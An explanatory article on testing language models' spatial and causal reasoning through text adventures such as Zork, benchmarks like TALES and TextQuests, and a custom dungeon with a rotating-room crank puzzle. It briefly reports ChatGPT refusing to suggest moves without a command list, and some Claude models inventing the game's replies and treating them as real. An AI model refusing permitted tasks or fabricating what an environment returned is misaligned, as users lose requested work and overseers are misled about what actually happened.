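# Spatial and Causal Reasoning by Language Models in Interactive Environments

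## What is being tested, and how a game tests it

Spatial reasoning is the ability to work out where things are and how to get from one place to another, and causal reasoning is the ability to work out what causes what. Language models are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Researchers test both abilities in these models by having them play games. The games include text adventures such as *Zork*, in which the player types commands and reads descriptions of rooms, as well as grid puzzles, video games and simulated laboratories. Each game is an *environment*, a simulated world that changes in response to actions and returns what the player can observe.

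A house with three rooms can show most of what such games demand. The player starts in the hall, knowing nothing about the house or how to win. The kitchen is north of the hall, the study is east of it, and a passage running south-east joins the kitchen to the study. The study's east wall has a shut door with no handle, and the player wins by walking through it into the garden. Pulling a lever in the kitchen opens the door if it is shut and shuts it if it is open. The lever springs back to its original position after each pull.

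### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and produces text. To play, it needs software that passes it the description of the hall, extracts a command such as "go north" from its reply, enters the command in the game and passes back the description of the kitchen. This software is called the *harness*. A model that runs in such a loop, reading an observation, choosing an action and reading the result, is called an *agent*. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model coupled with a harness and gives the harness six jobs: presenting observations, assembling the text that the model reads at each step, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing information that has to last, and checking results.

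A harness can be very simple. The one in *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of text adventures, is little more than a short instruction telling the model to aim for the highest score, answer with a single short phrase and try the "help" command when stuck. Each description from the game then enters the conversation as a user message, and each command as the model's reply. The conversation also serves as memory, since on its tenth move the model can see the previous nine.

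That arrangement may not work in long games because a model can read only so much text at once, so some harnesses keep notes outside the prompt. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for comparing memory systems, distinguishes two ways of using these notes. Either the model decides when to store or look up a note, or the harness fetches relevant notes before each turn and saves the exchange afterwards. The choice affects how to interpret a failure. If a model never returns to the lever, it may have reasoned badly, or the note about the lever may not have been in its prompt when it chose its move. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent's score as a score for the model and the harness together.

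### The house as a formal environment

*Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen) defines a household game much like this one by a set of states *S*, some of which are goal states *G*; a set of actions *A*; a set of observations *O*; and a transition rule *T*: *S* × *A* → *S*, which gives the next state for every state and action. A state of the three-room house consists of the player's room and whether the door is open, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 states before the player gets out. For the state "in the kitchen, door shut" and the action "pull lever", *T* gives "in the kitchen, door open". Nothing in this house happens by chance. *TextWorld* (2018), a system for generating text games, uses a more general definition in which *T* consists of probabilities and each action can earn a reward, usually points.

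The player sees a description of the room it is in, not the state itself. The hall and the kitchen each have the same description whether the door in the study is open or shut, so the six states produce only four different room descriptions. Researchers call this *partial observation*. Just after a pull, a player in the kitchen can tell whether the door is open only by combining the current description with a record of what it saw and did earlier. Jordan and colleagues' definition accounts for this by having the agent choose each action based on its goal and its memory, which is the sequence of past observations and actions.

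### Where things are

An *egocentric* description gives locations relative to the observer, and an *allocentric* description gives them relative to the world. Suppose a passage leads south-east from a kitchen to a study. That description is allocentric and holds whichever way the player faces. The egocentric description depends on how the player came in. The passage is behind and to the right of a player who enters from the hall facing north, and directly behind a player who arrives from the study. Compass directions in a text adventure are already allocentric, but a game that shows the view through a character's eyes gives egocentric information, which the player has to convert. *Navigating space and the developing mind* (Németh, Stojić and Nadasdy, 2025) reports that people convert in both directions, building a map from what they see and using it to predict what they should see next.

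All of this requires the player to keep track of its own position. One method, *path integration*, is to add up the moves. Suppose the hall is at (0, 0) and the coordinates count steps east and north. Going north brings the player to the kitchen at (0, 1), and going south-east from there adds (1, −1) and brings it to the study at (1, 0). This method works without landmarks, but errors persist. If the player walks into a wall and counts that as a step, every later position is off by one step until the player recognizes something familiar and corrects the error.

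Knowledge of a layout also varies in strength, and *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014) distinguishes three levels in human navigators. Suppose the player has gone from the hall to the kitchen and back, and then from the hall to the study. *Route knowledge* is a series of turns to make at familiar places, and it gets the player from the kitchen to the study only through the hall. *Graph knowledge* also covers which places connect to which, so the player can combine known passages into a path it has never walked. If it knew that the kitchen connects to the study, it could go through the kitchen when a fallen bookcase blocked the way from the hall to the study. *Survey knowledge* adds distances and directions. The kitchen is one step north of the hall and the study is one step east, so the player can predict that the kitchen's untried south-east exit leads to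 the study.

Many psychologists reserve the term *cognitive map* for survey knowledge in a single consistent coordinate system. A looser definition, which better suits games without measured distances between rooms, includes any representation of how places connect that supports new routes and shortcuts as well as routes already taken. A shortcut alone is weak evidence of a cognitive map because, as Németh and colleagues point out, path integration also produces shortcuts. Its running total of movements gives the direction back to the start. A tester learns more by changing the starting room, the destination and the open passages, then checking whether the player can still find its way.

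A player with no map makes recognisable mistakes. After pulling the lever, it might type "go east" in the kitchen, where there is a wall to the east, because going east from the hall once led to the study. Or it might type "open door" while the door is in another room. It may still reach the study by trying every exit, but in a house of thirty rooms that would use up most of the game.

### What causes what

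A perfect map is not enough to get the player out either. The lever in the kitchen opens the study door, but when the player pulls it, the lever springs back and nothing in the kitchen changes. A player with no causal model of the house looks for effects only where it acted, so it concludes that the lever does nothing. If it pulls the lever again to make sure, it shuts the door it has just opened. It then reaches the study, finds the door shut as before, and seems to have good evidence that the lever is useless. The lever has a *non-local effect*, one that appears in a different place or at a later time than the action that caused it. To find such an effect, the player has to guess that its action changed something elsewhere and go to other rooms to check.

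Watching is often not enough to settle the guess. If an earlier player always walks into the kitchen, pulls the lever once and then finds the study door open, recordings of that player leave three possible causes, since entering the kitchen, pulling the lever or the passing of time might open the door. The note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* distinguishes *association*, P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given that someone sees *x*, from *intervention*, P(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* given that someone makes *x* happen. Observations alone are not enough to answer questions about interventions. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie give the example of a shop that wants to know how doubling the price of toothpaste would affect its sales. Past sales at a high price are a poor guide, since the price may have been high because of a shortage that also affected every other shop.

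The direct way to find the cause is to experiment. The player enters the kitchen, touches nothing, and goes to look at the door. It then returns, pulls the lever once and looks again. If the door was shut on the first visit and open on the second, entering the kitchen is not the cause. The player makes a third trip with another pull to check that the door doesn't simply open after a while, and finds that a second pull shuts it. Pearl and Mackenzie add that someone who already has a good causal model can sometimes predict the result of an intervention from observations alone. A player new to the house has no such model, so it has to test its guess before relying on it in a plan.

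The map and the causal rules together make up a *world model*, a representation of an environment that predicts what each action will do. The language model may hold it internally or write it out. For the house, it could be a list of three passages and the sentence "each pull of the lever switches the study door". A player with this world model can compare plans without trying them, and can work out that two pulls will leave it locked in. A good world model is also easy to correct. If a player first wrote "the lever opens the door" and then finds the door shut after two pulls, it can change that one rule and keep the map as it is.

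### What a written question leaves out

A written puzzle can supply every relevant fact in a sentence: a lever in the kitchen opens a door in the study, you are in the hall, how do you get out? In a game, the player has to find the lever, connect it with the door and work out which details are irrelevant. Jordan and colleagues call an action *epistemic* if it improves the player's understanding of the situation without bringing the goal nearer, and *pragmatic* if it works directly towards the goal. Walking to the study to see whether the door has moved is epistemic when the player does not yet know what the lever does. A written question that supplies every fact leaves no need for epistemic actions.

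Errors also accumulate over a game. If any mistake is fatal, a player who gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Most games let a player recover from a mistake, so noticing and repairing an error matters as much as avoiding it. Some errors are false beliefs. For example, a player who decided that a lever does nothing and later finds a door open has to withdraw a conclusion it drew many moves earlier.

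A player can win without understanding the game, though, because someone who types commands at random will eventually reach the garden. For this reason, *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends requiring a navigating agent to declare that it has arrived, and giving it no credit for merely passing close to the goal.

A loss is even harder to interpret, because a game mixes spatial and causal reasoning with other abilities. The player may misread the display and take the lever for part of the wall. It may forget the lever or lose track of a long plan. Knowledge of the genre also helps, since anyone who has played a few adventure games will pull every lever and suspect that it affects a distant door. Cui and colleagues favour text games partly because they use plain language, whereas a model that has to act through code or formal commands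 may fail at the interface rather than the task. They also found that wasted moves are hard to identify even in plain text. A step that gains nothing may be aimless or may be sensible exploration, depending on what the player already knew. A player without a map and a player without the causal rule can both end the game stuck in the house with the same score. To tell them apart, a tester has to read the record of their moves, or supply the missing piece, such as a drawn map, and see whether the player then gets out.

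### Contamination and action efficiency

A model may also have been trained on the game's content or solutions, which is called *contamination*. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes how this can inflate scores. The risk is especially high for old and famous games. Programmers at MIT developed *Zork* in 1977, and Infocom released it in 1980. *Playing With AI* (2026), a study of language models playing *Zork*, acknowledges that the models may have been trained on walkthroughs. A model that had memorised "north, pull lever, south-east, east" would leave the three-room house in four moves without using a map or a causal rule. If the designer moved the lever to the hall, the memorised solution would fail, but a player who explores would do almost as well as before.

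Cheng and colleagues survey defences that include drawing tests from recent material, rewriting old tests, restricting access to them and generating new ones by program. The ARC Prize Foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that secrecy alone may not be enough. If the secret puzzles closely resemble public ones, a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. The foundation saw a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 on its earlier grid puzzles, which represent colours by numbers. The model's reasoning used the right colour for each number, although the prompt had not said which number stood for which colour. Knowing that levers tend to open doors is a milder kind of prior knowledge, and human players have it too.

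*Action efficiency* is the number of actions a player takes to reach a goal, usually compared with the number people take. Anderson and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar measure for navigation, called success weighted by path length. A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores ℓ / max(*p*, ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest path and *p* is the length of the path taken. The final score is the average over all attempts. If we count actions instead of distance, the shortest solution to the three-room house is four actions. A player who knows about the lever but returns from the kitchen through the hall takes five actions and scores 0.8, while a player who takes sixteen scores 0.25.

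A newcomer could find the shortest solution only by luck, so it is a harsh standard. Someone who first goes east, sees the shut door, takes the north-west passage to the kitchen, pulls the lever and comes straight back uses five actions, and has explored about as well as anyone could. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore compares models with people who are also seeing a game for the first time. Its measure penalises players who blindly try everything. It counts only commands sent to the game, so a model can reason at any length between moves without lowering its score.

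## Classic text adventures: Zork and its relatives

*Zork I* starts in a field west of a white house. The player enters the house, goes down into an underground empire and brings its treasures back to a trophy case in the living room. The player earns points for finding treasures, putting them in the case and reaching certain places, up to a total of 350, and loses points for setbacks.

The player knows the rooms only from their descriptions and has to remember, or draw, how they connect. It also has an inventory, the things it is carrying, and cannot carry everything at once. *zork-bench* (Aiken, 2026) describes one treasure that requires a map, a causal discovery and a plan for what to carry. The treasure is a platinum brick in a room so noisy that the player cannot take it until it types "echo". If the player's hands are full, it also has to put something down first. It then has to find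 the way back to the house.

In one part of the game, every room has the same description, a maze of "twisty little passages, all alike". People solve it by dropping objects as markers. A player might leave a sword in one room, go north, see no sword and leave a bottle there, then go east and see the sword again. The player now knows that the east exit of the bottle room leads to the sword room, and can map the whole maze by continuing this way. Without markers, the player could not tell a new room from one already visited. Adding up moves helps little, because the passages bend and the way back may not be the opposite of the way in.

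### Questions about the map

Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, had ChatGPT play *Zork I* through a person who typed its commands into the game and passed back the replies. This person also gave ChatGPT a list of valid commands at each step, because without one ChatGPT often refused to suggest anything. ChatGPT did about as well as the specialised game-playing systems of the time, which played poorly.

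The researchers then tested ChatGPT's map directly. They gave it the first 70 steps of a correct walkthrough and told it to remember how the locations lay relative to one another. Some questions gave a starting room and one or two moves and asked where the player would end up. For single moves, ChatGPT named the right room 75.0% of the time when the move was in the walkthrough and 29.1% of the time when it was the reverse of one in the walkthrough. Other questions gave two rooms and asked for the route between them. On two-move routes, ChatGPT scored 38.7% in the direction it had read and 3.8% in reverse, where random guessing would score about 1%. Asked how to get from the Cellar to the Gallery, it answered north and then east instead of south and then east.

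The forward and reversed questions drew on the same 70 steps, so forgetting the text cannot explain the whole gap between them. ChatGPT had something close to route knowledge, since it could often repeat a connection it had read but could rarely reverse it. It was also poor at choosing goals. Tsai and colleagues asked it for its next goal after each of the 70 steps, and it gave a sensible one 17 times. One of its other answers, given just after the player had climbed down a canyon wall, was to climb back up.

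*MANGO* (2024) extended this kind of questioning to many more games. According to *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025), the benchmark uses 53 mazes from text adventures and pairs each with one walkthrough that covers every location but not every path. The model reads the walkthrough and answers hundreds of questions about the maze. One question asks how to get from West of House to the Attic in *Zork I*. A correct answer is to go south to South of House, east to Behind House, in through the window to the Kitchen, and up the stairs. To find this route, the model has to pick out four connections from many other events in the walkthrough and join them in order. If the walkthrough covers a connection only in the opposite direction, the model also has to reverse it. Destination questions give the moves and ask for the final room, such as "Where are we if we go north and east from Cellar?"

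People find such questions easy, but GPT-4, the best model at the time, did poorly on them, and its accuracy dropped sharply on the harder ones. The *MANGO* experiments also suggested that a model that was better at mapping would play text games better. A model reading someone else's walkthrough doesn't have to decide where to go or what to try, so the next tests had models play whole games.

### Playing whole games

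*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 games by Infocom, the company that sold *Zork*. These games can take people more than 30 hours. Each model had 500 moves and saw the full history of the session at every move. The harness saved the game after each command and let the model return to any earlier point, as people do with saved games. The researchers measured progress by counting how many of a game's essential checkpoints a model passed. They did not use the games' own points, which often reward exploration rather than advancing the story.

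Every model played each game once without help and once with Infocom's official hint booklets in its prompt. The booklets give graded, often cryptic hints rather than a list of commands. GPT-5 made the most progress without them, at 37.8%, and reached 71.2% with them. Claude Opus 4.1 came second without them, at 33.9%, and reached 68.0% with them. Much of what held these two models back was therefore not knowing how to solve the puzzles. A model must still recognise where in the game a hint applies, and weaker models gained far less from the booklets. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, rose only from 12.0% to 18.1%.

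Cui and colleagues allowed only 100 moves in the main runs of *TALES* but covered a wider range of games. *TALES* has 68 tasks from games researchers built to train AI agents and 54 games written for people to play, including the *Zork* trilogy. Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on three of the four families of researcher-built games and 93.3% on the fourth, which consists of school science tasks. It scored 22.8% on the 54 games written for people. The move limit explains part of that gap, because many of these games are too long to finish in 100 moves. Even a player following a walkthrough would have only 58.2% of the points by then.

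The researchers labelled every faulty action in 28 game logs from four older Claude configurations. The weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, made about 39 errors per game. Around 25 of these were failures to learn from feedback, mostly repeating an action that had just failed, and fewer than 4 were errors in navigating or searching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning made about 6 errors per game, roughly 1 of them spatial. The researchers counted each repeated step in a loop as a separate error, which inflates Haiku's total, but repetition clearly wasted more moves than wrong turns did.

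*Playing With AI* concentrated on *Zork I*, with 40 runs of up to 500 moves by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with about 75 of the 350 points. The study puts the average at less than 10% of the game, although Aiken reads its chart as nearer 50 points. Half of the runs used a bare prompt, and the other half used one based on the game's original manual, which explained the commands, the combat and the purpose of the trophy case. The manual made no difference. ChatGPT 5.2 did worst, and several times it went back to the mailbox at the start of the game and tried to open it again after emptying it. Only Claude ever used the option to give up when it was going in circles.

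Extended reasoning did not help in that study either. Cui and colleagues found that reasoning models averaged 16.2% on the human-written games, compared with 10.0% for other models. The two results are compatible because the reasoning models were a different and partly newer group. When Cui and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, its overall score changed by less than one point.

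Aiken's *zork-bench* tests whether a map helps language models play *Zork*. Models play for 500 turns with no map, a tool for drawing their own, or a complete map. Most found no more than a couple of treasures and fewer than half of the rooms. When they drew their own maps, they all explored at a similar rate. With the complete map, their results varied widely, perhaps because it took up so much of the text they had to read each turn. A lack of map information was therefore not the only thing limiting them, but giving them a complete map is a poor test of whether they needed one if they could not use it well.

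Aiken also had people play the game, which *Playing With AI* did not. Programmers new to *Zork* played for an hour and got no further than the models, and Claude Sonnet beat them. The group was small and informal, and an hour is a short time for such a long game. Even so, the comparison makes a score of 50 or 75 out of 350 look less poor.

The harness also affects these scores a lot. Cui and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 18% on generated cooking games, and 39% when the prompt listed the commands the game would accept. They also found that several Claude models released after Opus 4.6, when they had to reply in plain text, often gave a command, then wrote the game's next replies themselves and treated the invented events as real. In one audit of Claude Opus 4.8, 478 of 1,100 responses contained such invented replies. On matched games, the model averaged 38.9% when it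 sent each command through a dedicated tool and 5.3% when it did not. A tester who saw only the lower score might have attributed it to poor spatial reasoning.

### Lost in the maze and stuck on the cliff

Some failures were plainly spatial. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a post about the Infocom tests, reports that all the leading models of the time struggled in the *Zork I* maze. *Playing With AI* gives an example from Claude Opus 4.5, which noted that the maze had a specific solution, then proposed either dropping items as markers or trying the exits systematically. In one run it dropped its lantern and later walked into a dark area with no way to light it.

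The study treats the use of markers as a mistake, on the grounds that a chatbot can retrace its steps from the conversation. That criticism is too harsh. The conversation records the player's commands, but it does not show whether the player has already visited the current room, since all the descriptions are the same. Markers solve that problem. The mistake was to use an object that the player would need later.

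In *Wishbringer*, another Infocom game, the player climbs a cliff and then has to get back down. Phan and colleagues found that most models could not get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had taken on the way up, which were still in the prompt. The researchers take this as a sign that models have trouble building and using a mental map. The problem may be more basic, because a player could get down without a map by reading the last few moves backwards and swapping up for down and east for west. The models either did not look up the moves or did not see that reversing them would work, much as ChatGPT had failed on reversed routes two years earlier.

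Models also lost track of objects. In *Zork I*, they misremembered a matchbook as dropped in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. By then the history could run to more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). As it grew, models became more likely to repeat old actions, get stuck in loops and treat objects as picked up when they were not. The harness had withheld none of the history, so these errors came from how the models used a long record.

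### The walkthrough puzzle

These results were strange because *Zork* is one of the best-documented games in existence. Aiken points out that people have posted walkthroughs, hint books and speed-running guides for decades, and that models have trained on much of the internet. A model that remembered a walkthrough should have finished the game.

One explanation is that early models had not memorised Zork. When Tsai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the walkthrough, it wrongly put a brass lantern in the mailbox. It had learned the game's aim and some of its places, but not the sequence of moves. Later models had clearly memorised more. Aiken saw some enter the loud room and immediately type "echo", which nobody would do without having read the answer.

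Another possible explanation is that the models lost track of their earlier moves. *Playing With AI* cites earlier research in which models overlooked information in the middle of long texts, so the record of a failed plan may have had no effect on a choice made dozens of moves later. More broadly, the paper attributes the models' failures to a lack of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, citing Melanie Mitchell's argument that AI systems do not notice when they are stuck.

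Cui and colleagues give a more specific account, in which earlier models would start on a remembered sequence, meet a death, a reset or some other event that was not in it, and then fall into unproductive loops. A memorised list of moves works only while the game matches the list. After that, the player has to work out where it is, what it is carrying and which part of the plan still applies. On this account, the models remembered much of the solution but could not get back to it after an interruption. If so, a model that remembered *Zork* no better but recovered better should suddenly score much higher, which is roughly what happened in 2026.

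### Zork I after October 2026

By October 2026, Cui and colleagues had run GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on all 54 human-written games, with 500 moves, maximum reasoning effort and five runs per game. The harness kept the full history in the prompt and blocked commands for saving, restoring and undoing. On *Zork I*, Claude Opus 5.5 collected all 350 points in every run, for an average of 100%, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 85.7%. The table compares these results with older ones. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *Playing With AI*, and the rest are from Cui and colleagues.

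| Player | Moves allowed | Share of the 350 points in *Zork I* |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100 | 13.3% |
| o3 | 1,000 | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 500 | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 500 | 100% |
| Walkthrough | 100 | 29.1% |
| Walkthrough | 400 | 100% |

Giving o3 ten times as many moves had raised its score by fewer than eight points, so the larger allowance does not explain the newer scores. Memory certainly played a part, since the summary of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on the first move of *Zork I* included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". The researchers think GPT-6 Astra differs from earlier models less in this knowledge than in its ability to return to the plan after a setback. That ability needs some spatial skill, since a player that has strayed from a route must find its way back. But a perfect score on *Zork I* no longer shows that a model can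 explore and map an unfamiliar place.

The models also fail to finish other old games. Across all 54, GPT-6 Astra averaged 66.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 57.0%, while following a walkthrough earns 95.8% in the same 500 moves. GPT-6 Astra never reached the maximum score in 29 games, and in 21 of those, following a walkthrough reaches it within the limit. In *Wishbringer*, the game with the cliff, GPT-6 Astra averaged 66.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 50.6%. Both scored only 11.7% in *Spellbreaker*, an Infocom game from the same family as *Zork*, although it can be completed in 500 moves by following a walkthrough. Part of the walkthrough puzzle therefore remains, because people have documented these games heavily too, yet the models' success varies enormously from one to the next.

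### Games that memory cannot solve

Aiken built *zork-bench* so that it can replace facts in *Zork*, such as turning a jewelled egg in a tree into a pot of gold under a mushroom, to keep models from relying on their memory of the game. Aiken left the results to a later post. Derek James instead wrote a new game, a small dungeon that Claude Opus 5 later solved, according to James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*.

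*Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Rably, Inat Aphone* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) also tested models without the help of ordinary common sense. In its household game, a player has 50 turns to deliver three objects to the right places, such as a book to a shelf. In the easy version, the objects are in plain view near their destinations. In the hard version, they start farther away, inside closed cupboards and other containers. Common sense is an advantage in this game because a player who has it can guess what a kitchen contains and knows that cupboards open.

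The researchers then replaced some of the words with invented ones. At the easy level they changed three nouns and one verb and explained the verb, so that a player puts a book on a shelf by typing "aphon decte stord". The medium level has nine invented nouns and three invented verbs, with no explanations. At the hard level every noun, verb and adjective for the things in the game is invented, apart from the basic commands, and the task is to change the state of objects. The player has to try a verb on an object and see what happens, which is a small exercise in finding causes by intervention. In a separate test with ordinary words, the researchers showed the player the layout by walking it through the rooms before the game began. The table shows the percentage of games in which each model met all its goals.

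| Version | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words, easy | 75.0 | 75.0 | 68.7 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary words, hard | 81.2 | 87.5 | 43.7 | 31.2 | 56.2 |
| Ordinary words, hard, layout given | 93.7 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 50.0 | 37.5 |
| Invented words, easy | 100 | 87.5 | 81.2 | 68.7 | 43.7 |
| Invented words, medium | 100 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 37.5 | 25.0 |
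| Invented words, hard | 93.7 | 87.5 | 43.7 | 12.5 | 0.0 |

Each version has only 16 games, so each game counts for about six percentage points and small differences are not meaningful. DeepSeek-V3 went from 56.2% on the hard deliveries to no wins when every word was new, which suggests that it had relied heavily on knowing what household things are for. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 did at least as well with invented words as with real ones, so it did not need familiar vocabulary to play the game. At the medium level, o3-mini's score dipped because it ran out of turns in some games and broke the rule for formatting commands in others. It won every game it finished, so a failure to learn the words does not explain the dip.

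Knowing the layout in advance helped Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.1 on the hard deliveries, but o3-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did no better or got worse. Some models in *zork-bench* also failed to play better with a map. The hardest invented-word games are a weak test of navigation, though, because they have only four rooms in a row.

Only one case involves the newest models, and it comes from a less famous game. Cui and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 500 moves in *Break-In* with the game's built-in hints switched off. In the game, a cockerel guards a chicken coop and will not let the player in. In its reasoning at move 177, the model connected a red hat with a rooster's red comb. It put the hat on at move 217, and at move 231 the cockerel looked closely at the player's head and let the player in.

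## A ten-room dungeon with a crank that turns a distant room

James wrote a private dungeon game in April 2026 so that no model could have seen its solution in training. It has ten rooms, eight objects the player can pick up and eleven fixed ones to use or read. The player has to collect a brass, a silver and a gold key and use all three on the final door in room 3.

Each key has its own puzzle, with riddles that hint at the answer. The brass key is in a container outlined in glowing moss, which the player can see only after putting out the torch. To get the silver key, the player has to focus light on a panel with a magnifying glass from room 6. To get the gold key, the player has to ring a bell near a secret compartment. The hardest puzzle comes first and involves a crank.

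The crank is in room 4, and its handle is in room 2. When the player fits the handle and turns the crank, room 5, a round chamber two rooms away, rotates, and a grinding sound comes through the walls. The chamber has two openings, and the player can walk between it and a neighbouring room only where an opening lines up with that room's doorway. A diagram on the wall of the crank room, which changes with every turn of the crank, shows the chamber as a circle with markers at north, east, south and west, green for an open passage and red for a closed one.

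Like the lever in the three-room house, the crank affects something outside the room it is in. The player also has to work out which way the chamber must face.

### Lining up the openings

The foyer, room 1, is east of the crank room and south of the chamber. A player going north from the foyer enters the chamber from the south. The foyer's doorway is fixed in its north wall, so the two rooms connect only when the chamber has an opening on its south side. The diagram is centred on the chamber, so a green marker at south means that the foyer's north doorway is open.

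An egocentric reading centres the diagram on the player instead. A player in the crank room who sees green at south looks for a new exit in that room's south wall. A player who knows that the chamber is north of the foyer may reason that going north requires a green marker at north. Both players have measured the direction from the wrong room, rather than confused left with right, since every direction in the game is a compass direction.

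Turning the crank until north is green probably never works. In *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*, James quotes notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made while playing. In those notes, the foyer's north doorway was shut at positions 1 and 4 and open at position 3. If the positions are quarter turns, positions 1 and 3 are half a turn apart. If the chamber's openings were on opposite sides, half a turn would not change whether the doorway was open, so they must be on adjacent sides. The table shows one arrangement that fits the notes.

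| Position | Chamber's openings | Foyer's north doorway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | North and east | Shut |
| 2 | East and south | Open |
| 3 | South and west | Open |
| 4 | West and north | Shut |

The foyer's doorway is shut whenever the chamber has an opening to the north. A player with the egocentric rule will set the crank, walk back to the foyer, find the doorway shut, and have seemingly good evidence that the crank does not control it. But the doorway is open in half of the positions, so a player who turns the crank at random will often get through without understanding the mechanism.

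### What the models got wrong

By mid-June, models up to Claude Opus 4.8 had all struggled with the crank. In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, James attributes several of their mistakes to a "locality bias", a tendency to look for an effect close to its cause. Some models mistook the diagram for the thing the crank was meant to move. This mistake is understandable, because the diagram is the only thing in the room that changes with each turn. Others thought the crank opened and closed the crank room's own exits.

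Models that connected the crank with the chamber almost always misread the direction. They treated a green marker at south as opening a doorway south of the room they were in. Many seemed to place the foyer and the chamber correctly but still concluded that both openings had to face north. A correct map did not prevent this error, because the map shows which rooms are neighbours and the player still has to reverse the direction.

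The models were also poor at experimenting. They struggled to combine turning the crank with walking around to look for changes, and when they noticed a change, they had great difficulty connecting it with something they had done several moves earlier. Sometimes they walked through the chamber by luck, so James had to read their reasoning to see whether they had understood it.

Written tests from the same spring found similar trouble with points of view. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) gave models the coordinates of a viewer, a target and a reference object, and asked where the target was relative to the reference object. Many models swapped front and back. If the target stood between the viewer and the reference object, they put it "behind" the object, as if the object were the viewer. GPT-4o scored 65.5 out of 100 for naming the right directions, and Gemini 3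 Pro scored 93.0. *SpatialText* (2026) found that much smaller models had the most difficulty with changing viewpoint, even when the prompt contained every fact they needed.

Gemini 3 Pro's score suggests that the best models of early 2026 could usually handle this kind of geometry when a question stated it outright. In the dungeon, the player isn't told that geometry is involved, and has to discover that a distant room is turning before it can work out which side of that room matters. The comparison is loose, however, because the models James names in his posts are all from Anthropic.

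### A harness that made the model experiment

James tried to fix these weaknesses one at a time by adding to the harness. By June, it required the model at every step to write down hypotheses about the game, predict which action would best test them, act, observe the result and revise the hypotheses. The harness also kept a detailed memory, an inventory and a map that the model could redraw and saw again before each move.

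By July the record also included a causal graph, in which an arrow leads from each cause to its effect. For the three-room house, the graph would contain an arrow from the lever to the study door. The last part of the record was a log of past actions and changes in the world. In another attempt to counter the locality bias, James had the model consider the world and its own actions as an all-knowing observer would.

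None of the additions he had made by June helped much. The harness could make a model state a hypothesis, but it could not supply the right one, which was that the crank affected a room the player could not see. A model that believes the crank opens an exit in the crank room will look there, find nothing and record that correctly. It may then decide that the crank was in the wrong position and try again in the same room.

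James suggested two possible causes in the models' training but tested neither. Learning to predict the next word might favour connections between things that are close together, or the training data might contain few step-by-step accounts of people solving puzzles with distant effects. Newer models solved the puzzle within two months, but nobody can tell whether a shortage of such accounts had been the problem without knowing what the newer models were trained on.

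### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

The obvious next model to try was Fable 5, which was supposed to be better at spatial reasoning. The US government had forced Anthropic to disable it three days after launch, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Ticong's *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (2026) reports that access returned around the start of July.

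James then compared a single run of Fable 5 with an earlier run of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet turned the crank, went back to the foyer on turn 18 and noticed that a doorway that had been shut was now open. It wrote that this "contradicts my model significantly" and that it might have misread the diagram. On turn 19 it entered the chamber and correctly concluded that the crank moved the chamber's openings, not the foyer's. So at least one older model had made the connection, though James could not get any model to make it reliably.

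But Sonnet did not add the connection to its causal graph, which matters because the player has to turn the crank several times during the game to reach different rooms. Fable 5 took similar actions and, at about the same point, added an arrow from position 3 of the crank to the open north doorway. It cited as evidence that the doorway had been shut at positions 1 and 4. This arrow covers only one position, whereas the conclusion Sonnet stated about the chamber was more general. But because Fable 5's arrow was in its graph, the harness would show it again before every later move.

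Over three trials, Fable 5 worked out the rotating room twice but never finished the dungeon. In August, James made a couple of changes to the harness and left it running overnight with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released on 24 July. By morning, Opus 5 had collected all three keys and opened the final door.

Opus 5 worked out what the crank did while testing two wrong guesses. It first guessed that the crank turned the foyer. It set the crank so that the diagram showed green at east, walked east into the foyer to check, found nothing changed and dropped the idea. It then guessed that the crank opened the gold lock between rooms 2 and 3 when the diagram showed green at south. It turned the crank to that position and went to look at the lock, noting that the trip would also let it check the foyer's north doorway again. The lock had not changed, so Opus 5 rejected this guess too. On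 its way back through the foyer, it saw that the north passage was open, realized what the crank did and corrected its causal graph.

Opus 5 was partly lucky. It chose the south position because of a false belief about a lock, and that position happened to open the passage it needed. The foyer lies between the crank room and room 2, so Opus 5 also seems to have walked through it on the way to the lock without noticing the open doorway. But it had planned a trip that could test more than one idea, and it connected what it saw with a crank it had turned some moves earlier. Earlier models had failed at these steps. Opus 5's mistaken hypotheses were also useful, because each one led it to leave the crank room and look elsewhere.

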